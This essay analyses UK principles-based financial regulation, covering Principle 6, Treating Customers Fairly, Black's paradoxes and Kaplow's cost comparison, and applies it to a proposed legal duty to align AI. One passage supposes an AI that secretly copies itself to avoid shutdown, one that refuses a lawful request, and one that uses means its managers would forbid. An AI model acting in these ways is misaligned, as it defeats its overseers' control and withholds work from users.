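# Principles-based financial regulation as an alternative to technical standards for vague legal duties, and its lessons for an AI alignment duty

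## What is an open-textured duty, and who can say what it requires?

Principles-based regulation sets broad, binding principles that state an aim and leave the method to the firm. The usual example is a duty to treat customers fairly. British financial regulators have used such principles since 1990, as Black, Hopper and Band (2007) recount in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*. The regulators gave content to the best-known of these largely through guidance, talks with firms and the threat of penalties, whereas other fields of law rely on detailed technical standards. Lawmakers who wanted to require AI developers to align their systems would also have to choose between these methods, because "align", like "fairly", does not tell a firm what to do.

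Suppose a lender sells its borrowers insurance that covers their repayments if they lose their jobs. The policy is lawful to sell, and the leaflet describes it accurately, but some of the buyers have already retired and could never make a claim. No detailed rule addresses selling job-loss cover to pensioners, and the only relevant law requires the lender to treat its customers fairly. Most people would say that the lender has treated the pensioners unfairly. Other cases are harder to judge. One buyer is on a six-month contract and could claim only in some circumstances. Another has a safe job and pays £20 a month for cover that hardly ever pays out. Two honest compliance officers could disagree about whether the lender has treated either of these buyers fairly.

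An open-textured duty is a legal duty whose words leave real doubt about what they require in particular cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the phrase into law from the work of Friedrich Waismann, who thought all language was necessarily open-textured, as Thornton explains in *Closing In on Open Texture*. Hart's example, reprinted on Harvard's *legal theory* page, was a rule against taking vehicles into a park. A car plainly counts as a vehicle, but roller skates may or may not. Hart said that general words therefore have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Lon Fuller, who opposed Hart in a 1958 debate that Schauer (2008) revisits in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, denied that a rule's wording could ever settle a case by itself.

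"Vehicle" describes a thing, whereas "fairly" expresses a judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002), lawmakers seldom forbid people to drive on "bald" tyres. They either set a minimum tread depth or ban careless driving, which requires whoever applies the ban to work out what care one road user owes another. Abstract words of this sort seem to have no exact boundary, though Ronald Dworkin held that they are not vague because they call for a theory, which will draw the line. No theory of careful driving will identify the exact tread depth at which a tyre becomes unsafe, and no theory of fairness will identify the exact chance of a successful claim below which job-loss cover becomes unfair to sell. What is fair also varies with the buyer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, accepts this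 in its *Principles for Businesses* (2025), under which the meaning of "fairly" depends in part on the client's characteristics.

A duty can become more certain without any change to its wording. Black and colleagues argue that a rule's certainty depends on whether the regulator, the firms and any tribunal agree about what it means. Their example is contract law, which requires "consideration" for a binding promise, a term that is clear to lawyers but to almost nobody else. In practice, then, it matters how the parties come to agree and whose view prevails if they don't.

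### Three ways to fill the duty

A standards body can set out in advance what a duty requires by issuing a technical standard, a detailed specification usually written by committees of industry experts. For job-loss cover, the standard might require the lender to ask each buyer's employment status and to refuse anyone who works fewer than sixteen hours a week. The lender then knows what it must do before it sells any policies, at least in the cases the committee thought of.

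European Union law ties such documents to legal duties through harmonised standards. The legislation sets broad requirements, such as that a toy must be safe. The European Commission then asks one of the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard that shows how to meet them. Once the Commission has accepted the standard and published its reference in the EU's *Official Journal*, a manufacturer who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat the product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. Manufacturers may ignore the standard, but they must then prove compliance another way. Article 40 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 extends this approach to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models.

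Courts interpret the duty after somebody has acted and somebody else has objected. In *Garner v Burr*, an English case of 1951 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. A statute made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed their decision. The Lord Chief Justice reasoned that Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces, and that iron wheels damage a road whatever they carry.

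The decision settled the point for later owners of chicken coops, but Burr could hardly have been sure of it when he set out. Hart thought such uncertainty unavoidable. In some borderline cases the law provides no answer, so the judge has discretion and the loser ends up with an obligation they did not determinately have when they acted. Dworkin replied that there is almost always a right answer for the judge to find. The lender's position is much the same on either view, since it learns what it should have done from a judgment, possibly years and many thousands of policies later.

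A supervisor works with firms continuously, before and after the sale. It might ask the lender how many claims each age group makes, find that buyers over 65 make none, tell the lender to stop selling to them, and publish the finding so that other lenders can check their own sales. Julia Black calls these exchanges "regulatory conversations". *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2010) describes them as repeated, reasoned exchanges that involve consultants and advisers but rarely consumers. The aim of the principle limits which readings the parties may agree on, so they could not adopt a reading of "fairly" that allowed the pensioners' policies.

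The obvious worry is how much discretion this gives the supervisor. In a recent example, New Zealand's Parliament has enacted a duty to treat consumers fairly, which the Financial Markets Authority enforces. Liu, in *How do we define 'fair' in finance?*, objects that such a duty hands wide discretion to "whoever interprets it next": even if the authority's present reading is reasonable, nothing guarantees that its successor's will be. Liu's article is an opinion piece that favours enforcing narrower existing laws instead, but its concern about changing interpretations is fair. A supervisor's expectations can shift from one letter to the next, whereas a published standard stays the same until someone revises it. Firms therefore carry what Black calls interpretive risk, the risk that they read a principle in good faith and the body with final authority to interpret it disagrees.

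Depending on the setting, a court, the regulator or an ombudsman may have the final say on what the duty requires, and Black notes that all three may have it in different forums. The United Kingdom has all three.

### Who holds which powers in the United Kingdom

Nearly all these powers come from the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which originally gave them to a single body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). In April 2013 a reform split the FSA's work between the FCA, which regulates firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

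The Act lets the regulator make binding rules without going back to Parliament. Its most general rules are the Principles for Businesses, which numbered eleven under the FSA and now number twelve. Principle 6 requires a firm to give proper weight to its customers' interests and "treat them fairly". Principle 12, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm that breaches a Principle is liable to disciplinary sanctions, though the FCA accepts that it must first show some fault on the firm's part. The FCA can also rely on the Principles when it restricts a firm's permission to do business or asks a court to order restitution. It warns firms not to treat its detailed rules and guidance as everything the Principles require, because it intends the Principles to cover situations that nobody foresaw.

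The pensioner with the useless policy cannot sue for damages under Principle 6 and would need some other legal basis for a claim. Section 138D of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets a private person sue for losses caused by a firm's breach of an FCA rule, unless the FCA has excluded that right for the provision in question, as it has for the Principles. The pensioner can still complain, and the regulator can still punish the firm.

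The Principles open the FCA's Handbook, where a letter beside each paragraph marks its legal status. The FCA's *Reader's Guide* (2019) explains these letters. Most paragraphs marked R are rules that bind firms. E marks an evidential provision, which has no force alone, but complying with or breaching it tends to show that a firm has kept or broken some other rule. G marks guidance. The Consumer Duty's requirement of good faith combines rules and guidance. In the FCA's *Cross-cutting obligations* (2023), one rule requires good faith towards retail customers, and another defines it by reference to honesty, fair and open dealing and customers' reasonable expectations. Guidance gives examples of bad faith, such as designing a product without taking account of customers' interests.

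Supervisors of open-textured duties use guidance more than any other instrument. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the FCA may issue guidance on any matter on which it thinks guidance desirable. Guidance does not bind firms, and according to the FCA (2025), neither do its speeches, case studies of good and bad practice, or letters to chief executives. But if a firm follows general guidance in the circumstances it was meant for, the FCA promises to treat the firm as having complied with the relevant rule. This promise resembles the presumption of conformity, except that the regulator writes the text itself and only the regulator makes the promise.

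Departing from guidance can still be risky for a firm, even though the guidance is non-binding. Under the enforcement guide that the FCA used until June 2025, departure was not presumed to be a breach, but the FCA could still use guidance and similar material against a firm. It could cite guidance to help show that the firm might reasonably have predicted that its conduct fell short, or to answer a complaint that it was judging the firm by hindsight. It could cite a past letter to a sector's chief executives to justify a higher penalty. The FCA also reserved the right to act where it had issued no guidance.

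Most contact between the FCA and firms is supervision, which the FCA's *Supervision* page defines as oversight "to reduce actual and potential harm to consumers and markets". Supervisors visit firms, ask for data and demand changes. They can order a skilled person review, which is a report by an outside expert at the firm's expense, or restrict a firm's business, either with its agreement (a voluntary requirement) or without it (an own-initiative requirement). Enforcement is the formal investigation of a suspected breach, which may end in a public finding and a fine. The law firm Kennedys says in *FCA supervision and enforcement trends in 2026* that the distinction between supervision and enforcement is becoming less useful for judging a firm's exposure, because the FCA now gets most of its results through early supervisory intervention.

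Some firms have always had closer conversations with the FCA than others. The FCA supervises around 35,500 firms. Historically, only about 60 to 70 of the largest have been under close and ongoing supervision, according to its *Dear CEO letter* (2025). The rest have mostly had to learn what "fairly" means from published material and from other firms' penalties.

A firm that disputes a fine or restriction can go to the Upper Tribunal, an independent judicial body that considers the evidence afresh. (Until 2010, a specialist Financial Services and Markets Tribunal heard these cases.) In disciplinary cases, the Upper Tribunal decides for itself what action the FCA should take, so its reading of a Principle replaces the FCA's when a firm contests a fine. Its decisions can be appealed to the higher courts on points of law.

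Customers can instead take individual complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles them without the cost of a court case. The ombudsman decides according to what is, in its opinion, "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the firm. The pensioner who cannot sue on Principle 6 can therefore still get compensation, and a run of similar decisions amounts in practice to a rule about who may buy job-loss cover. The government thinks this has gone too far, and in its *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026), HM Treasury undertook to stop the ombudsman acting as a "quasi-regulator". The ombudsman would have to find in a firm's favour on any part of a complaint where the firm had met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, and would have to ask the FCA about rules that seem ambiguous.

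A bill to change the test had reached committee stage in the House of Commons by late November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* page (2026). Lord Sikka objected in the Lords that firms would win if they "ticked the right boxes", according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* debate page. His objection is strong where the rules are detailed. It applies less well to Principle 6, because a firm that has complied with Principle 6 has, by definition, treated its customers fairly. For that Principle, the reform would mainly move the final say on what it requires from the ombudsman to the FCA. HM Treasury recognises that broad rules are a special case and plans a power to exclude particular rules from the new test or treat them differently, with the Principles and the Consumer Duty in mind.

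| Who decides | By what means | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Statute | Firms, the FCA, the ombudsman and the courts |
| FCA | Rules, including the Principles | Firms within each rule's scope |
| FCA | Guidance, speeches, letters, examples of practice | No firm; the FCA treats firms that follow general guidance as compliant |
| FCA | A fine or restriction on a named firm | That firm, unless it succeeds in the Upper Tribunal |
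| Upper Tribunal | Decision on a disputed FCA action | The firm and the FCA, subject to appeal |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Decision on one customer's complaint | The firm, if the customer accepts |
| Higher courts | Judgment | The parties, and lower courts through precedent |

### What an alignment duty would be

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims and respect the limits that it should. An alignment duty would legally require AI developers to ensure that their systems do so. This duty is only a proposal, although some statutes come close to it. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Recital 110 of the Act mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", but recitals explain an EU regulation and are not binding. California's Transparency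 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address several routes to catastrophe, including a model evading its developer's control. Both laws are about managing certain severe risks, so a developer could comply with either without having shown that its system pursues the right aims in ordinary use.

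Like "fairly", the duty would have a core of clear cases. A system that secretly copies itself to an outside server to avoid being shut down is misaligned on any reading. Other cases are less clear. An assistant may refuse a lawful request because its developer has told it to, serving the developer's aims against the user's. A system that a company has told to cut costs may use lawful means that the managers would have forbidden if they had thought of them, or means that please the managers but harm the neighbours. Whether these systems are aligned depends on whose aims count and how far an instruction extends beyond its words, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about both. Principle 6 at least names customers as the people whose interests the firm must respect. The definition of alignment uses only the word "should", without specifying whose aims count, so a legislature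 that enacted the duty would have to choose between developers, users and the public, or leave that choice to whoever works out the details.

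## Why would a regulator prefer principles to detailed rules?

Detailed rulebooks tend to grow. A firm finds a gap in one rule, the regulator writes another rule to close it, and the new rule has gaps of its own. By 2007 the FSA's Handbook was several thousand pages long. In April of that year the FSA gave four reasons for wanting to rely more on its Principles, which *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) sets out.

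The FSA's first reason for preferring principles was that detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the misselling of financial products to the public. It also expected principles to last longer, since a requirement about outcomes can survive market changes that make a prescriptive rule obsolete. Third, senior managers and small firms could absorb eleven Principles more easily than thousands of pages. Small firms made up over 90% of those the FSA regulated, according to the Smaller Businesses Practitioner Panel's *The SBPP Welcomes FSA Paper*. Finally, the FSA wanted substantive compliance, where firms serve the purpose of a rule and don't just obey its wording.

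The argument that principles work better than detailed rules is weaker than it looks. The Principles were in force alongside the detailed rules for much of the time that firms were misselling, and neither prevented it.

The argument about substantive compliance is better. Black and colleagues illustrate it with rules on how quickly a broker must carry out customers' orders. A rule might require the broker to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but a broker could escape it by combining small orders into a large one, and some customers would be better off if the broker took longer. Adding definitions and exceptions might make the rule fit its purpose better, but it would also make the rule harder to apply, and each exception would give brokers another way round it. A broker can't easily evade a duty to treat customers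 fairly, though it may not know what the duty requires.

The FSA always meant to keep some detailed rules. Investment Executive reported that the FSA's new conduct-of-business rules would be about half as long as the old ones. They would keep detailed provisions where EU directives required them, or where the FSA saw no other practical way to protect consumers.

Black also finds more self-interested motives. London was competing with New York for financial business, and a reputation for flexible regulation helped it. Earlier, the FSA's predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, had issued Britain's original ten Principles mainly to establish its authority over the industry's self-regulatory bodies, which it had no power to direct. These motives don't make the FSA's four reasons wrong, but they do make a regulator's enthusiasm for principles poor evidence that principles work.

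### Counting the costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two approaches by cost. (His "standards" are what British regulators call principles, and have nothing to do with technical standards.) Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to settle their content in advance. Principles usually cost more to use. Each firm has to work out what they require before it acts, and an adjudicator may have to work it out again afterwards. The comparison can take the form of a simple sum:

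total cost = drafting cost + number of cases × (cost of advice + cost of adjudication)

A "case" here is any occasion on which a firm must decide what the law requires. The cost of adjudication is an average over all cases, most of which never reach a tribunal. The figures below are invented.

| | Detailed rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | £2,000,000 | £200,000 |
| Advice per case | £100 | £500 |
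| Adjudication per case | £20 | £100 |
| Total for 1,000 cases | £2,120,000 | £800,000 |
| Total for 10,000 cases | £3,200,000 | £6,200,000 |

The rule costs £1.8 million more to draft but saves £480 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 3,750 cases. On this reasoning, legislators should write detailed rules for common situations and principles for rare ones.

Technical change can change the answer. Suppose the 10,000 cases arise over ten years, and the regulator has to redraft the rule at full cost whenever changes in the market make it out of date. With two versions, the rule costs £5.2 million and is still cheaper than the principle. With three, it costs £7.2 million and the principle is cheaper. The comparison therefore depends on how many cases each version can govern before it goes out of date, which is the FSA's durability argument in numerical form.

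A principle also needs upkeep, because guidance goes out of date. If the regulator spent £500,000 on guidance three times in the decade, and this halved the cost of advice and adjudication, the principle would cost £4.7 million in total. That is less than either the principle without guidance or the rule in three versions, but these numbers are invented and others could reverse the result.

The sum also leaves out who pays and whether firms comply. The regulator pays for drafting and firms pay for advice, so a regulator that looks only at its own budget will choose principles too often. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A lender that won't pay £500 for advice will guess, and a bad guess will harm its customers.

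### Principles in the rulebook and principles in practice

Once a regulator starts issuing guidance, firms can no longer tell from the wording of its rulebook how it will regulate them. Black therefore distinguishes formal principles-based regulation, in which the rulebook contains principles, from substantive principles-based regulation, which is a way of dealing with firms. Either can exist without the other. British Columbia passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 and never brought it into force, but its securities commission still changed how it supervised. Conversely, the accounting provisions relevant to the collapse of the American energy company Enron were almost identical in the United States and Britain, but British regulators escaped much of the blame, partly by describing their approach as principles-based.

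Black lists five features of substantive principles-based regulation, and a regime may have some or all of them. In regulatory conversations, supervisors and firms settle disagreements by asking what a principle is for rather than parsing it like a contract. Enforcement is responsive, which means the regulator negotiates first and imposes heavier sanctions in stages if the firm fails to improve. The regulator also focuses on outcomes and describes them with words such as "fairly" instead of numerical targets, which hospitals and other public services have been good at gaming.

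The remaining two marks concern what firms must do for themselves. Firms take on more responsibility for working out what a principle requires, and they and regulators keep arguing about how much. Firms want specific guidance, while regulators don't want to provide free consulting. In *The Practitioner Panel welcomes FSA paper on Principles-based regulation*, the chairman of the Financial Services Practitioner Panel said that the industry had been calling for clarity about what the FSA expected.

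The regulator also relies on firms' internal controls, checking whether a firm's systems will produce the right results instead of checking each sale. The FSA encouraged good management by offering the prospect of lighter supervision and lower capital requirements, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*. The weakness is that a firm designs its systems to make a profit, and Black observes that if profit and good treatment of customers always went together, there would be no reason to regulate the firm.

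Giving firms this responsibility increases their interpretive risk, the risk of reading a principle differently from the regulator or tribunal. Black describes two ways for the regulator to reduce it. The regulator can issue guidance to help firms avoid wrong readings, and it can limit the consequences of those readings by enforcing the principles with restraint or allowing a defence for firms that took proper care. If the regulator instead punishes every minor breach, firms will demand detailed rules and the principles will fall out of use.

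### Seven paradoxes

Black then identifies seven paradoxes, in each of which a benefit of principles also produces its opposite. The interpretive paradox is that general words can acquire precise meanings that outsiders don't know. For example, the rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, don't specify how much of a company's share capital must be available to the public, but in practice the exchange expects at least 10%. The communicative paradox is that plain language helps managers see the purpose of a rule, but the regulator then explains the rule in so many speeches and papers that firms fear they have missed something.

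The enforcement paradox is that principles lose credibility if nobody enforces them, but turn into detailed rules if enforcement is too harsh. Principles also give an inspector fewer specific requirements to cite. A reluctant employer can argue at length about what counts as a "safe system of work", but not about a rule that gives the size of a fire door.

Two more paradoxes arise inside the firm. The first is that principles can give a strong compliance department more influence but overload a weak one. Black cites a PwC survey in which 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete understanding or acceptance of compliance was a significant obstacle. The second, the ethical paradox, is that principles encourage firms to ask what is right, but the risk of a wrong answer also encourages them to treat compliance as one more risk to manage. A firm that does this may consider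 breaking a rule and accepting the penalty.

The compliance paradox is more serious for anyone who values principles for their flexibility. Firms that are free to choose their own methods may all choose the most cautious one. The American law professor Steven Schwarcz called this the "principles paradox". A firm that can't tell how a court will read a principle may behave as if detailed rules bound it. His examples came from the courts, but Black thinks regulators could make the problem worse because their reasoning is harder for firms to predict. The lender in the earlier example might refuse job-loss cover to everybody on a fixed-term contract, including people who would benefit from it. This would be safe for the lender because people refused a policy probably won't complain to the ombudsman, while customers with a useless one may. People later complained that firms over-applied the Consumer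 Duty too.

Firms may also behave alike without being especially cautious. Consultants sold similar compliance systems to many firms under Treating Customers Fairly, and Black mentions anecdotal reports of an "arms race" to buy the latest. She had no detailed research on what firms did with these systems, so this part of the argument is a hypothesis. If it is right, guidance is an imperfect remedy, because clearer examples of good practice would make firms less fearful but would also give them all the same thing to copy.

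The last paradox concerns trust, which Black thinks is key to many of the others. A firm has to trust the regulator not to punish a reasonable mistake, and the regulator has to trust the firm to pursue the aim of the principle when nobody is checking. Working together can build this trust, but a firm will never speak candidly unless some already exists. *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007) cites an episode that suggests how easily a regulator can strain this trust. In 1999 the FSA's chairman assured investment banks that it would bring few cases for breach of a Principle alone. In 2006 its chief executive, John Tiner, said that this was no longer the leadership's position. The FSA was entitled to change its mind, but the change showed banks that such assurances might not last. The FSA lost faith in the approach with the 2008 financial crisis and then dropped the "principles-based"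 label.

Several regulators have begun using principles, which would have been impossible if the trust paradox were literally true. A modest amount of trust is presumably enough at first, particularly if the regulator can fall back on penalties. As Black acknowledges, detailed rules don't necessarily avoid these problems either. A firm can weigh the likely penalty for breaking a precise rule against the gain, and a weak compliance department will struggle under any rulebook.

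### Can people apply vague words consistently?

All of this assumes that people can come to agree on what a vague word requires. The best evidence comes from nursing homes. In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for them, after negotiating the wording with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One called for a homelike environment and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit they had expected inspectors to disagree about such phrases.

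They tested this in a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An independent rater, an experienced nurse, visited each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. Without consulting each other, the rater and the team marked every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They gave the same mark for the homelike environment in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. For the total score across all 31 standards, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

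American inspectors had far more precise rules but agreed with each other far less often. By 1986 there were over 500 federal standards, and most inspectors had to check state rules as well. In a Wisconsin study of 20 homes, state and federal teams agreed on only 8% of the 437 deficiencies cited. In Tennessee, where two teams visited 21 homes a day apart, the second team cited only 25% of the regulations that the first had cited. Another study, covering three states, found a higher figure of 58%.

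Braithwaite and Braithwaite, who with their colleagues watched about a hundred inspections in the United States and Australia, think that making each part of the law more precise made the whole less consistent. Nobody can keep a thousand regulations in mind. American inspectors tended to notice a problem and then search for a regulation to cite, so what they cited depended on how hard they searched. One said that they used 10% of the regulations repeatedly and most of them never. Australian teams had 31 standards and could discuss the evidence on all of them. On this argument, a broad standard can be more certain than a set of rules when problems are complex and vary from person to person.

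However, the American percentages count only deficiencies, whereas the Australian ones also count the standards that both sides marked as met. With 500 regulations to check, two teams could disagree about almost every deficiency and still agree on more than 90% of the ratings. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that the Australian raters agreed about failures as often as about passes, and that on 12 of the 31 standards fewer than half the homes passed. So the gap is probably real, but we can't measure it by comparing 88% with 8%.

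It is also hard to say how much of the gap is due to vagueness. The Australian standards were few as well as vague, and a short list of precise rules might have done equally well. Training must have helped, since 93% of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. The study compared inspectors only within the same state, and the fieldwork suggested that inspectors in different states applied the standards differently.

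A survey in New Zealand gives some idea of how far people agree about fairness without training. *Understanding Fairness in Financial Services* (Scragg, Pakinga-Barber and colleagues, 2024), a paper published by the Financial Markets Authority, reports a survey of 2,998 people, who each rated the fairness of four short scenarios from a set of 33 on a scale from 0 to 10. When a bank took over a year to refund fees it had charged by mistake, 86% called this unfair by giving it a score of 3 or less. But people evidently don't simply side with the customer, since 86% called it fair when a lender refused a loan to a woman who had repeatedly failed to repay earlier ones.

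Opinion was more divided about a salesperson who earned a bonus by talking a customer into more expensive health insurance. Overall, 62% thought this was unfair, including 75% of people aged 65 and over but only 40% of those aged 18 to 24. Views also differed by ethnicity, with 87% of non-Māori respondents and 76% of Māori considering the slow refund unfair.

Scragg and colleagues are too generous in describing consumers' understanding of fairness as "remarkably consistent". They wrote 29 of the scenarios to describe potentially unfair treatment, but only 17 of those struck at least half of respondents as unfair. If the answers are sorted into unfair, neutral, fair and "don't know", two people picked at random would agree on the slow refund about 75% of the time, but on the sales bonus only about 44% of the time. The Australian inspectors agreed more often about "homelike", even though they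 had to find out the facts for themselves. Ordinary intuition seems to be enough for people to agree on clear cases of unfairness, but agreement on the others probably has to come from training and discussion.

### What the British record should show

If these arguments are sound, they should help predict what happened when the FSA and then the FCA put principles into practice. If the FSA was right that principles are more effective, misselling should have become rarer, or the regulator should at least have caught it sooner. Kaplow's analysis implies that firms should have spent heavily on advice at first and less as guidance built up. The guidance should have grown longest on the questions that came up most often.

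If the compliance paradox is real, some firms should have withdrawn useful, lawful products, and many should have bought similar systems. If heavy fines destroy principles-based regulation, firms should have asked for more detailed rules after the largest penalties. If people learn what "fairly" means mainly through conversation, the few dozen large firms under close supervision should have understood it better than the thousands that had to rely on published material.

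## How did Treating Customers Fairly give the word "fairly" a content?

Under Principle 6, a firm must have "due regard" for its customers' interests and "treat them fairly". The FSA did not change that wording during Treating Customers Fairly (TCF), its programme to make firms apply it. It gave the wording meaning by publishing what it expected of firms, checking what they did, and publishing what it found.

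Writers disagree about when the programme began. Barefoot's *Lessons from London* puts the launch in 2000, and Gornitzki's *Handle with care* puts it in July 2005. Georgosouli's *Payment Protection Insurance (PPI) Misselling* gives 2006 but also cites a 2001 FSA discussion paper about treating customers fairly after the point of sale. The 2001 paper is the best starting point. According to a BBC report, the FSA was already concerned about poor complaint handling, products that didn't match their advertisements, and exit penalties that held up switching. All three concerns reappeared in the outcomes it published five years later. The later launch dates probably refer to new phases of the same programme.

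### From the point of sale to the whole life of a product

When a pensioner complains about useless job-loss cover, several people have already made mistakes. Someone designed the policy without asking who could claim on it, someone else chose which borrowers would get the leaflet, and a bonus for each sale gave the salesperson a reason not to ask about retirement. A programme that covered only what happens after the sale would have missed these mistakes.

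The FSA therefore widened its scope. According to MPA's *FSA publishes progress report on fair treatment of customers*, it ran a pilot study with six of the largest retail groups, reviewing their procedures at various stages of the "product life cycle". In July 2004 it listed what firms should think about: product design, marketing, the sale, staff pay, support after the sale, complaint handling and management information. Supervisors then spent six months examining how more than 80 firms were responding. Compliance Monitor's *Fairness in practice* reports that some firms were still asking what the FSA expected them to do in practice.

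The FSA's suggestions in reply included stress-testing new products from the customer's point of view, as Insurance Times' *The FSA tells industry treating customers must take priority* reported. For job-loss cover, this might mean imagining a retired borrower, a contractor and a nurse with a permanent post, and working out what each could claim.

If an insurer designs the cover and a lender sells it, each may think fairness is the other's job. Under a guide on the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook website, both should consider how their actions affect the customer at every stage. In *Treating customers fairly* (2008), a progress update, the FSA complained that providers too often thought that using a distributor relieved them of any responsibility. It commended providers that compared each distributor's sales with forecasts and investigated unusual spikes. An insurer that did this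 might find that one lender was selling a surprising amount of job-loss cover to people over 65.

### The six outcomes

In July 2006 the FSA set out six outcomes it wanted for consumers, and it repeated them in May 2007 in *FSA announces progress made on TCF and sets further deadline*. The table paraphrases them and adds an invented example of how they apply to job-loss cover.

| Outcome | What it might mean for job-loss cover |
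|---|---|
| 1. Consumers can be confident that fair treatment is central to the firm's culture | Staff can turn away an unsuitable buyer without losing pay |
| 2. Firms design products to meet the needs of identified groups, and target them accordingly | The lender aims the cover at employees and leaves pensioners off the mailing list |
| 3. Consumers receive clear information before, during and after the sale | The leaflet states prominently who cannot claim, and the lender reminds borrowers as they near retirement |
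| 4. Any advice is suitable and takes account of the consumer's circumstances | The adviser asks about employment before recommending the cover |
| 5. Products perform as firms have led consumers to expect, and service is both acceptable and as expected | If the leaflet promises payment within a month of redundancy, the insurer pays within a month |
| 6. Consumers face no unreasonable barriers to changing product, switching provider, claiming or complaining | A customer can claim or cancel without making repeated phone calls |

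The outcomes still use words that call for judgement, such as "clear", "suitable" and "unreasonable", but they make some disagreements easier to settle. If two compliance officers disagree about whether the lender treated a pensioner fairly, they can ask which group the insurer designed the cover for and whether the pensioner belonged to it.

They also rule out reading Principle 6 as a duty only to be honest. The lender's leaflet was accurate, so on that reading the lender could have thought it had done nothing wrong. Outcome 2 makes that view much harder to defend, because a product can be described accurately and still not meet a pensioner's needs.

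Firms decided how to achieve the outcomes. According to Investment Executive, TCF did not prescribe how firms should design products, what they should disclose or how they should treat complaints, and senior managers were expected to work these things out. The FCA has kept the same list of outcomes, which it describes as "core to what we expect of firms" in *Fair treatment of customers*.

Culture, the subject of Outcome 1, is hard to inspect. The FSA's *Treating customers fairly* (2007) gave supervisors a framework covering leadership, strategy, decision making, controls, recruitment and training, and reward. The FSA had visited 21 firms to check the framework and reviewed past enforcement cases, skilled person reports and private warnings. It had also tested whether the framework would have identified problems already found at other firms.

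The FSA illustrated each heading with examples it had seen. At one firm, the chief executive and chief operating officer doubted the ability of many of the firm's advisers, but the sales director saw no problem, and it was unclear what anyone was doing about it. The FSA did not intend the framework as a checklist, since firms with different cultures might all treat their customers fairly.

### Mystery shoppers and published examples

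Supervisors needed to know what happened when a customer walked into a firm. For *Quality of Advice Process in Firms Offering Financial Advice* (2006), the FSA visited 50 advice firms, reviewed 528 transactions and arranged mystery shopping at 50 firms. Mystery shoppers pose as customers and report what the adviser says and does.

The mystery shoppers found problems that a customer's file might not reveal. In more than three-quarters of the files from the visits, the adviser had adequately established the customer's attitude to risk, but in about two-thirds of the mystery shops, the adviser's explanation of risk was inadequate or unclear. An adviser can record a customer's attitude to risk and still explain risk badly, so a supervisor who read only the files would have overrated the advice. Some firms also told shoppers that they could pay a fee instead of commission, but in about half of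 those cases the adviser then actively discouraged them from doing so.

The FSA published examples of good and poor practice side by side. In one good example, a customer wanted to invest a lump sum. The adviser noticed that the customer's mortgage would run past his expected retirement age and that he had little saved for emergencies, and raised both as priorities. In a poor example, a firm recorded a customer's spending only as "within income" without assessing it, so it could not show that the customer could afford its recommendation. The FSA also thought too few advisers treated repaying debt as a priority, since it earned them no commission. Firms could infer from this that fair advice sometimes means not selling anything.

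The FSA's use of examples was a little like the way courts develop the law case by case, but the FSA chose the cases itself and usually described each in a sentence or two. A court's judgment sets out the facts and the losing side's arguments, which helps later readers see whether their own case is different. Readers of the FSA's examples often had to guess which detail had decided the case.

### Management information and the three deadlines

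Supervisors could not sit in on every sale, so the FSA wanted firms to monitor themselves. It asked for management information, the data a firm's managers use to see what is happening to customers. The FSA's *Treating Customers Fairly Management Information* (2006) reports a survey of 44 firms, the vast majority of which expected less than 20% of this information to come from new or additional data. The FSA agreed that firms should not generally need much additional data, and suggested they begin with the complaints, cancellations and sales figures they already had.

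Interpreting the figures was harder. Sales below plan might mean that a product was too complicated for its intended buyers, while sales above plan might mean that the marketing had oversimplified or misled. In 2008 the FSA made a similar point about customers switching products. Low switching might mean that customers were content or that the firm had made leaving too difficult, and high switching might mean that advisers were encouraging needless switches. Firms therefore had to find out why a figure was high or low before they could use it as evidence of fairness.

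The 2008 update included suggestions for payment protection insurance (PPI), the industry's name for the kind of cover in the lender example. Firms could track how many claims they rejected and why. They could also track how many customers cancelled the insurance but kept the loan, which might suggest they had never wanted the insurance. One firm examined its rejected claims to find customers who had bought the wrong product. It then refunded the cost or paid the claim, whichever was higher.

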